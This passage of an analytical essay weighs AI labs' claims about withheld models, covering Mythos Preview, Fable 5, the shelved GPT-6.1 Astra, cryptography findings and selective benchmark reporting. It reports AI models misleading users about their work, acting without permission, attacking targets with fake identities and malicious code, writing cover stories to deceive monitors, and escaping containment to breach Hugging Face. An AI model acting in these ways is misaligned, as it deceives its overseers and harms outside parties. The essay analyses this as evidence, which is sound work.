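Khlaaf's other objection, about existing tools, still has no full answer. Epoch found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners had up to $100 million of free usage for the search, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. This is closer to a comparison,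 but the update doesn't give the amount of searching done with each model.

Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, goes further and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and objects to having to take Anthropic's data on trust. Epoch takes the more moderate view that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. An executive at Cisco, a Glasswing partner, also says in The Star's *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) that the model helped experienced staff reduce false positives.

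Even a perfect record of the flaws a model has discovered would not show how much harm it could do to the public, because that depends on who gets the model, how quickly defenders install patches, and what attackers could already do with other tools. An anonymous source quoted in The Star thought the bigger problem was organisations' limited ability to process so many reports. The same source said Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, which would matter if unskilled attackers got hold of it.

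### What withholding cost Anthropic

Anthropic gave up whatever it would have earned by selling Mythos Preview to everyone. It also promised the $100 million in credits, though that usage would have cost it less to provide if its prices include a profit. After the credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), so the programme gave Anthropic some valuable future customers.

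Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" and likened its message to telling people that it had built a bomb and "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). Anthropic was at first giving the $100 million away, but Altman is right that the publicity was valuable. Marcus says that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the warning. Altman also runs Anthropic's closest competitor, so he had a reason to play down Anthropic's new model.

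How much Anthropic could have sold matters more. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI, hardly a neutral source either, told investors in a memo the week of the announcement that it had added computing capacity faster than Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* connected the memo with Mythos and mentioned observers who doubted that Anthropic had enough capacity to offer such a large model widely.

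Better evidence came from Anthropic. Its draft announcement, which leaked in March, described the model as "very expensive for us to serve" and said the company was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos*. Anthropic wrote the draft before anyone had accused it of hiding a shortage, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the cost. The Information also reported that Anthropic's annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of the year, and that its service was becoming less reliable because it didn't have enough servers.

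Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that Anthropic has said its motive was purely safety. The system card's use of "largely" leaves more room for other reasons.

A shortage of chips doesn't explain very well how Anthropic restricted the model. A company that could serve only a few customers would normally choose those willing to pay the most and let them use the model for anything. Anthropic gave free access, favoured organisations whose software many others depend on, and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. A desire for publicity could account for some of this, but the choice of partners fits a worry about hacking better than it fits a shortage.

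A model can also be dangerous when the company lacks the capacity to serve it widely. If Anthropic couldn't have served many customers in April, it gave up less revenue by withholding the model because of a real danger. Outsiders can then learn little from the decision about what the company would do if caution were expensive. They would need to know how much a general release would have earned in April, and Anthropic has not published an estimate.

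### Whether a rule required it

A footnote in the system card partly answers this. Anthropic wrote that its decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks.

Anthropic had assessed Mythos Preview under the policy for its potential to help people make known or new chemical and biological weapons, to act against its developers' intentions, and to automate research. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and thought the risk from new kinds of weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. None of these categories covers ordinary hacking, which Anthropic gave as its main reason for withholding the model, so the policy set no level of hacking ability at which Anthropic had to stop.

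One could see the footnote as a sign of sincerity, because Anthropic chose to give something up when its rules didn't require it to. Printing the footnote was also candid, since a claim that the policy required withholding the model would have sounded more impressive. But a voluntary decision is much easier to time for publicity than a required one. It is also weak evidence of what the company would do with its next model, particularly if that model's danger is less flattering.

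Even if the policy had covered hacking, it would not have constrained Anthropic much. Earlier versions made the company decide, for each threat, whether a model needed the protections of a particular safety level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced them with a version that relies more on its overall judgement of risk, and that same month it began using Mythos Preview widely inside the company. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf describes the change as dropping the "veneer of safety" that Anthropic had used to market itself. Whether or not she is right about the motive, outsiders should give little weight to a rule the company can loosen whenever it likes.

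Anthropic did make some commitments about later releases. In the April system card, it said it planned to block clearly malicious uses of generally available models with strong hacking skills and, in many or most cases, risky requests that could also have a legitimate purpose. In the Glasswing announcement, it said it didn't plan to release Mythos Preview but hoped to offer models of the same class once it had better safeguards, which it would first test on a less dangerous model. These statements were vague about timing, but outsiders could compare them with what the company did next.

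### The release of Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after the warning, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, describing it as a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted this with the company's earlier position that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Marcus took the quick release as confirmation that the danger had been hype, writing that Anthropic had tacked on some guardrails and rushed the model out.

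Fable 5 has classifiers, programs that screen each request for subjects such as hacking and biology. *Behold Mythos!* explains that the system can then refuse to answer or pass the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's early data, at least 95% of sessions involved neither step. Customers could therefore use nearly all of the new model's abilities, while the classifiers, when they worked, blocked the ones Anthropic had warned about.

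Anthropic had said in April that it would do roughly this, so the release doesn't refute the warning. A drug company that delays a medicine until it has a safer dose hasn't shown that the original dose was harmless. The release would have weakened Anthropic's case much more if the company had sold the same hacking ability to everyone without new safeguards.

But the other explanations also predicted a release. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, 60% less than for Mythos Preview. This suggests it had made the model cheaper to run, as the leaked draft said it would before any general release. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had also confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the release. Dianne Na Penn, a product executive at Anthropic,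 told Nolan that the reason for the timing was "very much" greater confidence in the guardrails.

The safety, cost and publicity explanations all predict a release within a few months, so the release barely helps to choose between them. What Anthropic continued to withhold is better evidence. It introduced Claude Mythos 5 on the same day as Fable 5, but only for vetted partners. It charged the same price for both, so Mythos 5 presumably didn't cost much more to serve, and a shortage of chips was no longer a good reason to keep it from the public.

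Suppose somebody thought in May that danger and scarcity were equally likely to be the main reason for withholding Mythos Preview. They might have expected a safeguarded public model by June with a probability of 60% in either case, so its arrival wouldn't change their mind. But suppose they gave Anthropic a 90% chance of keeping the unrestricted version private if danger was the reason, and 30% if it was scarcity. The probability of danger would then rise to

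0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

A sceptic could reply that the company gave up little with the second restriction, since most customers lost nothing by using Fable 5 and having a secret, more powerful model is good for the company's image. If continued restriction was therefore 60% likely even if scarcity was the original reason, the probability that danger was the original reason rises only to 60%.

Anthropic kept the restriction in place for months, interrupted only when the US government ordered it to withdraw both models. It extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, and in October set up three levels of access for security professionals. Anthropic still limits the later model described in *Claude Mythos 5.2* to vetted defenders and life scientists. A temporary chip shortage in the spring can't easily explain restrictions that have lasted this long.

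GPT-5.5 casts more doubt on the warning than Fable 5 does. Epoch mentions the sceptics' argument that OpenAI released a model with comparable scores and no cyber catastrophe followed. If Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, withholding it protected people for only a few weeks. If Epoch is right that the version Anthropic's partners used was well ahead, the release of GPT-5.5 doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released that version. Either way, a lab has less reason to withhold a model as rivals catch up, so even an honest lab might have released its model sooner than it expected.

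The speed of the change in June is still awkward for Anthropic. In its update of 22 May, it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It also wrote that it looked forward to a general release "in the near future", once it had developed much stronger safeguards, so the release of Fable 5 was no surprise. But by its own account, Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards only 18 days before it relied on new ones to release the model.

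Patching hadn't removed the danger in the meantime. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, and developers had fixed 75. The safety of the June release therefore depended mainly on the classifiers. Anthropic said it had tested them extensively against attempts to bypass them. Penn admitted that they might block some harmless requests at first. Customers notice and complain about that kind of error, but an attacker who gets past a classifier has no reason to report it.

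Anthropic's claim in June that Fable 5 was safe to sell deserves at least as much scrutiny as its claim in April that Mythos Preview was not. The company stood to gain sales from releasing Fable 5, with a share offering coming up, while withholding Mythos Preview meant giving up an unknown amount of sales.

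## Models shelved after tests or kept for internal use

Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview made the model sound more impressive. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra because the model misled users about its work and acted without permission. That explanation gave OpenAI no similar benefit, since customers don't want to pay for a model that behaves this way.

### Why an unflattering reason is easier to believe

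Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. If the agent skips a payment but reports making it, somebody has to check all its work, which removes most of the reason for using it. If it logs in to a system without permission, the company may be held responsible for the intrusion. An agent with these faults is both dangerous and a worse product, even if the model is very capable in other ways.

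A lab whose model is merely disappointing would do better to release it than to use this excuse. In the earlier example, such a lab earned 10 by releasing its model and 20 by pretending the model was too powerful to release. Suppose admitting to deception earns the lab 5 in credit for caution but loses it 15 because customers start to doubt its other models. The lab would end up with −10, compared with 10 from releasing the model.

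But a lab whose model really does deceive people also loses 10 by admitting it. If the lab can cancel the model without anyone noticing, it will prefer to do that, because it then loses nothing. So an admission of misalignment is fairly believable, but outsiders probably hear about only some of the models that labs shelve for this reason.

The fault also has to be unimpressive, because a lab that describes its model as clever enough to outwit its own researchers is boasting again. OpenAI reported a more ordinary fault in GPT-6.1 Astra.

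### What OpenAI said about GPT-6.1 Astra

Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, first reported in *The Wall Street Journal* on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas and wasn't reliable enough to release safely. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also proceeded with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

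The model had improved in other ways. Zeff reported that it was better than OpenAI's previous models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that it had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. The improvement and one of the faults may therefore have had the same cause. An agent that never stops to ask will finish more tasks alone and score higher on a test that counts only finished tasks. Some of that gain might disappear once OpenAI trained the model to ask.

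Outsiders can't tell how large the regressions were. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, points out that the *Journal* did not identify the two safety evaluations. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so GPT-6.1 Astra could have regressed from GPT-6 Astra and still been no worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The British government's AI Security Institute had a less favourable view of GPT-6 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports the institute's finding that the model made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. When the institute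 published the finding, on the day of the *Journal*'s story, GPT-6 Astra had been out for more than three weeks, so OpenAI's decision about its successor doesn't mean that models already in use were free of such faults.

Jackson thought that OpenAI had made the right decision but that a private company should not be the one making it. Senator Chris Van Hollen took much the same view in a post reproduced in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter, 2026). He had asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra and was still waiting for answers to his questions.

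Jackson also expected people to call the announcement a stunt to excite investors. He answered that many people who work on AI sincerely fear it, and that investors had lately been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. The cancellation also came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. The risk of harm to OpenAI's business is a better argument against the stunt explanation than researchers' sincerity, which is weak evidence of why a lab's executives announce something.

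But OpenAI also had something to gain. Beaumont notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined calls for the industry to slow down. The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. For a company in that position, credit for caution may be worth much more than the 5 in the example.

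### Whether safety was a cover for a mediocre upgrade

GPT-6.1 Astra may not have been much of an advance, since it was due only a month after GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September. The evidence that it offered something new is weaker than the number of articles suggests. Gangwar, who wrote that people expected a major improvement, was summarising the *Journal*, whose named source worked for OpenAI.

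However, a lab doesn't need an excuse for a mediocre upgrade. It can release the model with a modest announcement, or skip it and wait for the next one. OpenAI could reasonably have done either. Willison (2026) observed that GPT-6 Astra seemed to score higher than Anthropic's Fable on most of the benchmarks OpenAI reported, so a small improvement on Astra would not have been embarrassing.

OpenAI still sold a smaller model from the GPT-6.1 generation, GPT-6.1 Sol. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists its prices. According to Jackson, OpenAI also planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra. A base model is the model a lab has before the further training that shapes its behavior. OpenAI would have had less reason to keep this one if it had thought the base was weak, so the plan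 fits better with a fault that came from the later training.

OpenAI's record gives its claim of danger a little more support. The company also cited danger when it slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August, and that model turned out to be strong. Axios reported that OpenAI planned to limit the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers even after the general release.

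On 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's model for the hardest projects. In OpenAI's comparisons, reported by Newsroom America, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and 9 percentage points higher on a test of scientific work, at less than a third of the cost on both. OpenAI also cut the price per token by 20%.

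These results show that OpenAI could soon produce a better model, presumably from the same base, but not how good GPT-6.1 Astra was. Seven weeks may be long enough to fix a mediocre model, and 5.2 points is not a huge gain. Cost changed more, so GPT-6.1 Astra could have been a modest improvement or an expensive one.

It is possible to put rough numbers on all this. Suppose somebody thought at first that a misaligned model and a mediocre one were equally likely. If a lab would give an explanation like Jain's for half of its misaligned models but for only 5% of its mediocre ones, the probability of misalignment rises to

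0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05) ≈ 91%.

If the political climate made the excuse attractive enough for labs to use it for 20% of mediocre models, the probability would be 71%. The sceptic's reading is still possible, but it requires a lab willing to damage confidence in its own products to avoid announcing a small improvement.

A more plausible version is that GPT-6.1 Astra was both misaligned and a fairly modest upgrade. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so shelving the new model meant giving up only the extra revenue it would have brought in. If that revenue was 10 and the expected damage from the model's faults was 15, OpenAI would shelve it, but if the revenue was 40, OpenAI would be tempted to release a model with the same faults. Safety can therefore be the real reason a lab shelves a modest upgrade, even if the lab would have released a breakthrough with the same faults.

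Outsiders can follow up using OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has sections on "blocker deception" and internal deployment. To judge the September decision, they would need to compare GPT-6.1 Astra's scores with those of its predecessor and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the same tests.

### Proving strength by publishing a model's work

A lab can remove the suspicion of weakness without releasing anything customers could use, by publishing something the model produced that is very hard to make and easy to check. Mathematical proofs are the best example. A proof can take decades to find, but a program such as Lean can check a formal version line by line, so readers don't have to trust the lab. Publishing a proof is a verifiable disclosure of strength that gives away much less than releasing the model would.

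In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites this as a public display of the capabilities the labs hold back, along with an unreleased OpenAI model that helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions that the Riemann proof was in Lean.

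In October, OpenAI and Anthropic had both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, needs exponential time in the worst case. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits an internal Claude model with finding the core algorithm without human input. Anyone can check that the algorithm works, but people outside Anthropic have to trust its claim that the model found it. This matters less for a famous old problem, because it would be even stranger if a person had secretly solved it.

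Such a result can change the probability that a withheld model is dangerous. Lab A often trailed its rivals, and most of the models it withheld were weak. If it publishes a proof too hard for any weak model, the remaining explanations for withholding are that the model is dangerous or that it is strong and safe. These are equally likely, so the probability of danger rises from 11% to 50%. For Lab B, which usually led, such a proof raises the probability from 73% to 89%.

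These figures assume that labs rarely withhold strong, safe models, but a lab might withhold one because it is too expensive to serve. The cost of running a model for one proof is a poor guide to the cost of serving millions of customers, and a lab may spend far more on a famous theorem than any customer would pay for an answer. If high costs led Lab B to withhold half of its strong, safe models instead of a tenth, the probability of danger after a proof would be 62%.

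A proof also says little about reliability. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem at each attempt. If the lab lets it try 5,000 times and a proof checker throws out the failures, the chance of at least one correct proof is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%.

Outsiders can't tell from a published proof whether the model that produced it nearly always fails or succeeds half the time. But a customer who asked the less reliable model for a single piece of work, with no automatic way to check it, would nearly always get a wrong answer. Labs also choose which results to announce, so a count of solved problems is much more informative if the lab reports how many it tried and what it spent on them.

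Safety is the hardest thing to infer from a published proof, because the proof doesn't show the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. A proof checker catches a model that falsely reports having finished a proof, so the published version contains no trace of the earlier lies. It also doesn't show whether the model tried to use tools without permission. Because a checker can catch false claims, mathematics may be one of the best uses for a strong model that its lab doesn't trust. That would explain why a lab publishes the model's work but withholds the model.

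### What employees told Axios

Mills reported in Axios on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story" to deceive the monitors that read it.

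Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option under debate was to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, perhaps giving outsiders limited access through products for business, science or mathematics. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". It had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson disputes that the companies have much stronger models or that staff are worried about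 them.

The strength of the evidence from two dozen sources depends on whether they learned what they know independently. Suppose each person's account is 1.5 times as likely if the models are uncontrollable as if they aren't. If the 24 accounts were independent, together they would multiply the odds that the models are uncontrollable by 1.5^24, or nearly 17,000. If all 24 people were repeating one alarming presentation, the odds would rise only by a factor of 1.5, which would raise the probability from 50% to 60%, for example. The true factor is somewhere in between, since the sources came from at least two companies but many of them had probably heard the same discussions.

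Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist, so the article can't show what share of staff agrees with them. Anonymity protects people who might lose their jobs for speaking, but it also means nobody will hold them to account if they are wrong. Staff who own shares benefit when the public hears that the company has an astonishing model in reserve, but lose if the public concludes that the company can't sell it.

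The mathematical results confirm that the internal models are strong, and public incidents show that control has failed at least sometimes. Kanchwala recounts how two OpenAI models escaped containment and breached the developer platform Hugging Face, and Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible. The claim that nobody can make the strongest models safe enough to release has less support. It rests mainly on the judgement of the sources, who disagreed about it.

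The Hugging Face breach also shows why withholding a model protects people less from misalignment than from misuse. Withholding a model that is good at hacking keeps it away from criminals. But a misaligned model can exceed its permissions while the lab's own staff are using it, and outsiders may not know they are exposed (though some laws, including SB 53, impose duties on labs that use models internally). A regulator who hears that a lab has shelved a misaligned model should therefore ask whether the lab has stopped running it.

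If labs kept all their frontier models internal, outsiders could learn almost nothing from a lab's decision not to release one. Labs would withhold weak, dangerous and merely expensive models, so people would have to rely on published results, incidents and leaks.

### Cryptography findings that the labs restricted

Publishing a model's work is sometimes dangerous. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography and told the US government. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) said that the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

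That statement would be hard to judge on its own, because a lab with a serious attack would keep the details secret, and so would a lab that wanted credit for a minor one. Disclosure carries real risks, which any lab can cite as its reason for secrecy.

Governments then gave outsiders more evidence about the unpublished discoveries. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026), from The Record, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had distinguished these discoveries, which concern cryptography now in use, from work on newer systems that Anthropic had published days earlier. US officials responded to the discoveries by urging a faster switch to new encryption, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *The New York Times* also reported that the National Security Agency had asked both labs to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small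 team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The labs did not announce a pause in their statement.

Official confirmation helps because an agency doesn't profit from making a lab look brilliant, and would waste a lot of other people's money if it hurried them into replacing their encryption for nothing. Suppose outsiders at first thought there was a 30% chance that the findings were serious. If officials would urge a faster switch in 80% of cases where the findings were serious and 5% where they weren't, the probability rises to

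(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 87%.

The answer depends heavily on the 5% figure. Governments already wanted organisations to adopt quantum-resistant encryption, and may use any opportunity to repeat that advice. If they would have issued the same warning in 40% of cases where the findings were minor, rather than 5%, the probability is only 46%. A request to pause research would be more unusual and therefore stronger evidence, but the source for it is a press report.

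The US standards agency NIST said on 3 December, in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026), that it remained confident in its standards after assessing Anthropic's published results. This neither confirms nor refutes the secret results. The public also does not know which systems the secret findings affect, how expensive an attack would be, or how much of the work the models did. But once governments have acted on the findings, the missing details are no longer a sign that the labs have little to show.

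## Evaluation results left out for models that are released

The public at least knows that the cryptography findings exist. When a lab releases a model and leaves some test results out of the announcement, readers often can't tell that anything is missing. They see good scores but don't know whether the lab ran ten tests or two hundred. Medicine has the same problem with drug trials that companies never publish.

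### Reporting the best of many scores

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) studies what happens when the buyer, unlike Milgrom's sceptical buyer, doesn't know how much data the seller has. Its example is a hedge fund that trades with its own money before it takes in outside investors, and later shows them its record. The investors don't know when the trading began, so the manager can leave out a bad start. However long the record is, the manager may have dropped an earlier stretch, so investors stay suspicious and unraveling fails.

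In Jiang's model, some fund managers include poor early returns that they could have cut from the record they show. If every fund with a poor record showed nothing, investors would think so badly of those funds that one with only slightly poor returns would rather show them. Some funds do, and investors end up valuing them no more highly than the funds that show nothing. A few bad results in a lab's report therefore don't prove that the lab has published everything.

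Chance makes selection more misleading. Suppose a model's true score on a benchmark is 60, but individual runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 5. If the lab runs the benchmark n times and publishes the highest score, the published score will on average be

60 + 5 × e(n),

where e(n) is the average highest value among n random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Runs | Average published score |
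|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 62.8 |
| 5 | 65.8 |
| 10 | 67.7 |
| 20 | 69.3 |
| 50 | 71.2 |

A reader who knows the number of runs can subtract the difference. The first few extra runs add the most to that difference, and it is smaller on a less noisy benchmark.

A score is harder to interpret when the reader doesn't know how many times the lab ran the benchmark. Suppose a model is equally likely to be weak, with a true score of 60, or strong, with a true score of 70, and the lab reports 70. If the lab ran the benchmark once, the model is 88% likely to be strong. If the lab picked the best of 20 runs, the model is almost certainly weak, because a strong model's best score would have averaged about 79. A reader who thinks one run and 20 runs are equally likely should put the probability of a strong model at only 35%. This hurts a lab that ran the benchmark only once, since it can't easily prove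 that it has no other scores. It could avoid this suspicion by announcing the test beforehand or letting someone else run it.

For dangerous capabilities, the highest of many scores is the right one to publish, because attackers can also try many times. If a model gives useful help with an attack in 10% of attempts, a lab has a 10% chance of finding the problem if it tries once and an 88% chance if it tries 20 times. Readers still need to know the number of attempts, but the concern here is that there were too few.

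### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, compare two anonymous answers to a prompt and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for the strength of each opponent. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could enter several unreleased variants of a model under false names and publish only the best result.

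Singh and colleagues collected a sample of the contests from January to March 2025 and identified the companies behind the anonymous models. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for vision. Google had 10, and academic labs had none. Willison, who follows new models closely, wrote that the scale of this testing surprised him. Ordinary readers of the leaderboard therefore had little chance of knowing how much to discount the scores.

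The size of the benefit is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their results are inconsistent. In their summary of the findings, they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but in the main text they report about 50 points from testing 20, even though testing more variants should give a larger gain.

They also ran a small experiment on the leaderboard. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the rankings, and they entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

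LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disagreed with much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the error margins of the identical copies overlap, so chance could explain the differences in their scores. That is correct, but a lab that publishes its best score benefits from chance. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high.

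LMArena itself estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily, and the estimated gain does depend on that spread. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points among their scores, while a gain of 11 points from 50 variants requires only about 5.

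Part of the spread may also reflect real differences in quality between variants. If one variant is better than the others and the lab releases it, customers get a better model and the higher score is deserved. LMArena argues that any sizeable gain has to come from real improvement of this kind, and that helping labs find their best model is good. However, Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that customers could use the version on the leaderboard.

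The part of the gain that comes from luck fades as new people vote. Suppose a model's score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, and later votes count equally. After another 3,000 votes the error will have halved, and after 27,000 more it will be about one point. By then, journalists and customers have already seen the launch-day score. For companies that had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena said it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each company to a few variants at a time, such as three.

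LMArena also says that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could take part. Readers could therefore have known that selection was possible, but not how much it had affected a particular score. The number of variants is little evidence that Meta's model was weak, since a lab with a strong model also has to choose between final candidates. It mainly helps readers judge how far to trust the winning score.

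### Late and missing system cards

Developers sometimes release a model without a system card, the document that reports its safety results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, its name for a system card, until 16 April. It said that the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card and said that it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July but did not publish a model card until 20 August.

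None of these gaps was good evidence of weakness, because customers could try the models themselves. Each company's behaviour also suggests an explanation other than danger.

Google's case was mainly a dispute over what counts as a release. Labelling a model "experimental" warns customers that it may change or fail, but doesn't stop anyone from misusing it. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that civil society groups thought Google DeepMind was breaking its public commitments through a "novel way to release new models". The three-week delay also makes the release look rushed. A lab that has finished its safety tests by release day can publish at least a table of results that day, so a late document suggests that either the tests or the paperwork weren't ready.

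OpenAI said, in effect, that GPT-4.1 was too far behind its best models to need a separate safety report. This claim of weakness is more believable than a claim of danger, because it is unflattering and customers could check it. But a model behind the frontier can still be unsafe, as California's legislators noted, and OpenAI was deciding for itself which of its models needed a report.

Grok 4 is the most suspicious of the three cases, because xAI said it had tested the model, which gave sceptics reason to suspect that the unpublished results were bad. The model card released in August weakens that suspicion a little, since a company determined to hide its results would not have published one. Haste explains the delay at least as well as bad results do. Either way, people used the model for six weeks without safety information that would have been most useful before they started.

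A lab's habits matter here too. If it often publishes late, another late card says more about its priorities than about the model.

### Testing before and after safeguards

Even a system card published on time can mislead if it reports tests from only one stage of a model's development. Before releasing a model, labs add safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or adding filters that block them. They can test the model before adding these safeguards, after, or both. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues that labs should report both results, because either one alone can give a false picture.

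Three invented models show how. The figures are the share of harmful tasks that each model helps a tester complete.

| | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 2% |
| Model B | 3% | 2% |
| Model C | 80% | 40% |

If the labs publish only the results after safeguards, A and B look equally safe, although B is safe because it is weak and A is safe only as long as its safeguards work. Anyone who finds a reliable way around A's safeguards, or steals the model and removes them, gets a tool that succeeds at 80% of the tasks. If the labs publish only the results before safeguards, A and C look equally dangerous, although A's safeguards stop nearly everything and C's stop only half.

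A low score after safeguards therefore leaves the same doubt as a withheld model, since the model could be weak, or dangerous but under the lab's control. A regulator would want to know how well the lab guards a dangerous model against theft, but could largely ignore that question for a weak one. The difference also matters for the lab's next model. If the current model is safe only because it is weak, a more capable successor may need safeguards that the lab has never had to test.

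The paper's survey of leading labs found that they rarely tested models both before and after adding safeguards, used methods that were hard to compare, and often reported results too vaguely to guide policy. Labs have one good reason to leave out the results from before safeguards were added, because attackers learn from a high score that the safeguards are worth breaking. The paper proposes requiring labs to give both sets of results to approved government bodies.

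### Redactions and the people who can see behind them

A lab can also publish a safety report with parts removed. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the most important claims in AI safety are often the hardest for outsiders to reproduce. One of their examples is Mythos Preview, which they chose because its disclosure was the most cooperative they could find. Despite the long system card and the outside tests, important parts of Anthropic's risk assessment remained redacted. The paper proposes that a lab unable to show its evidence even to confidential reviewers should make a weaker claim.

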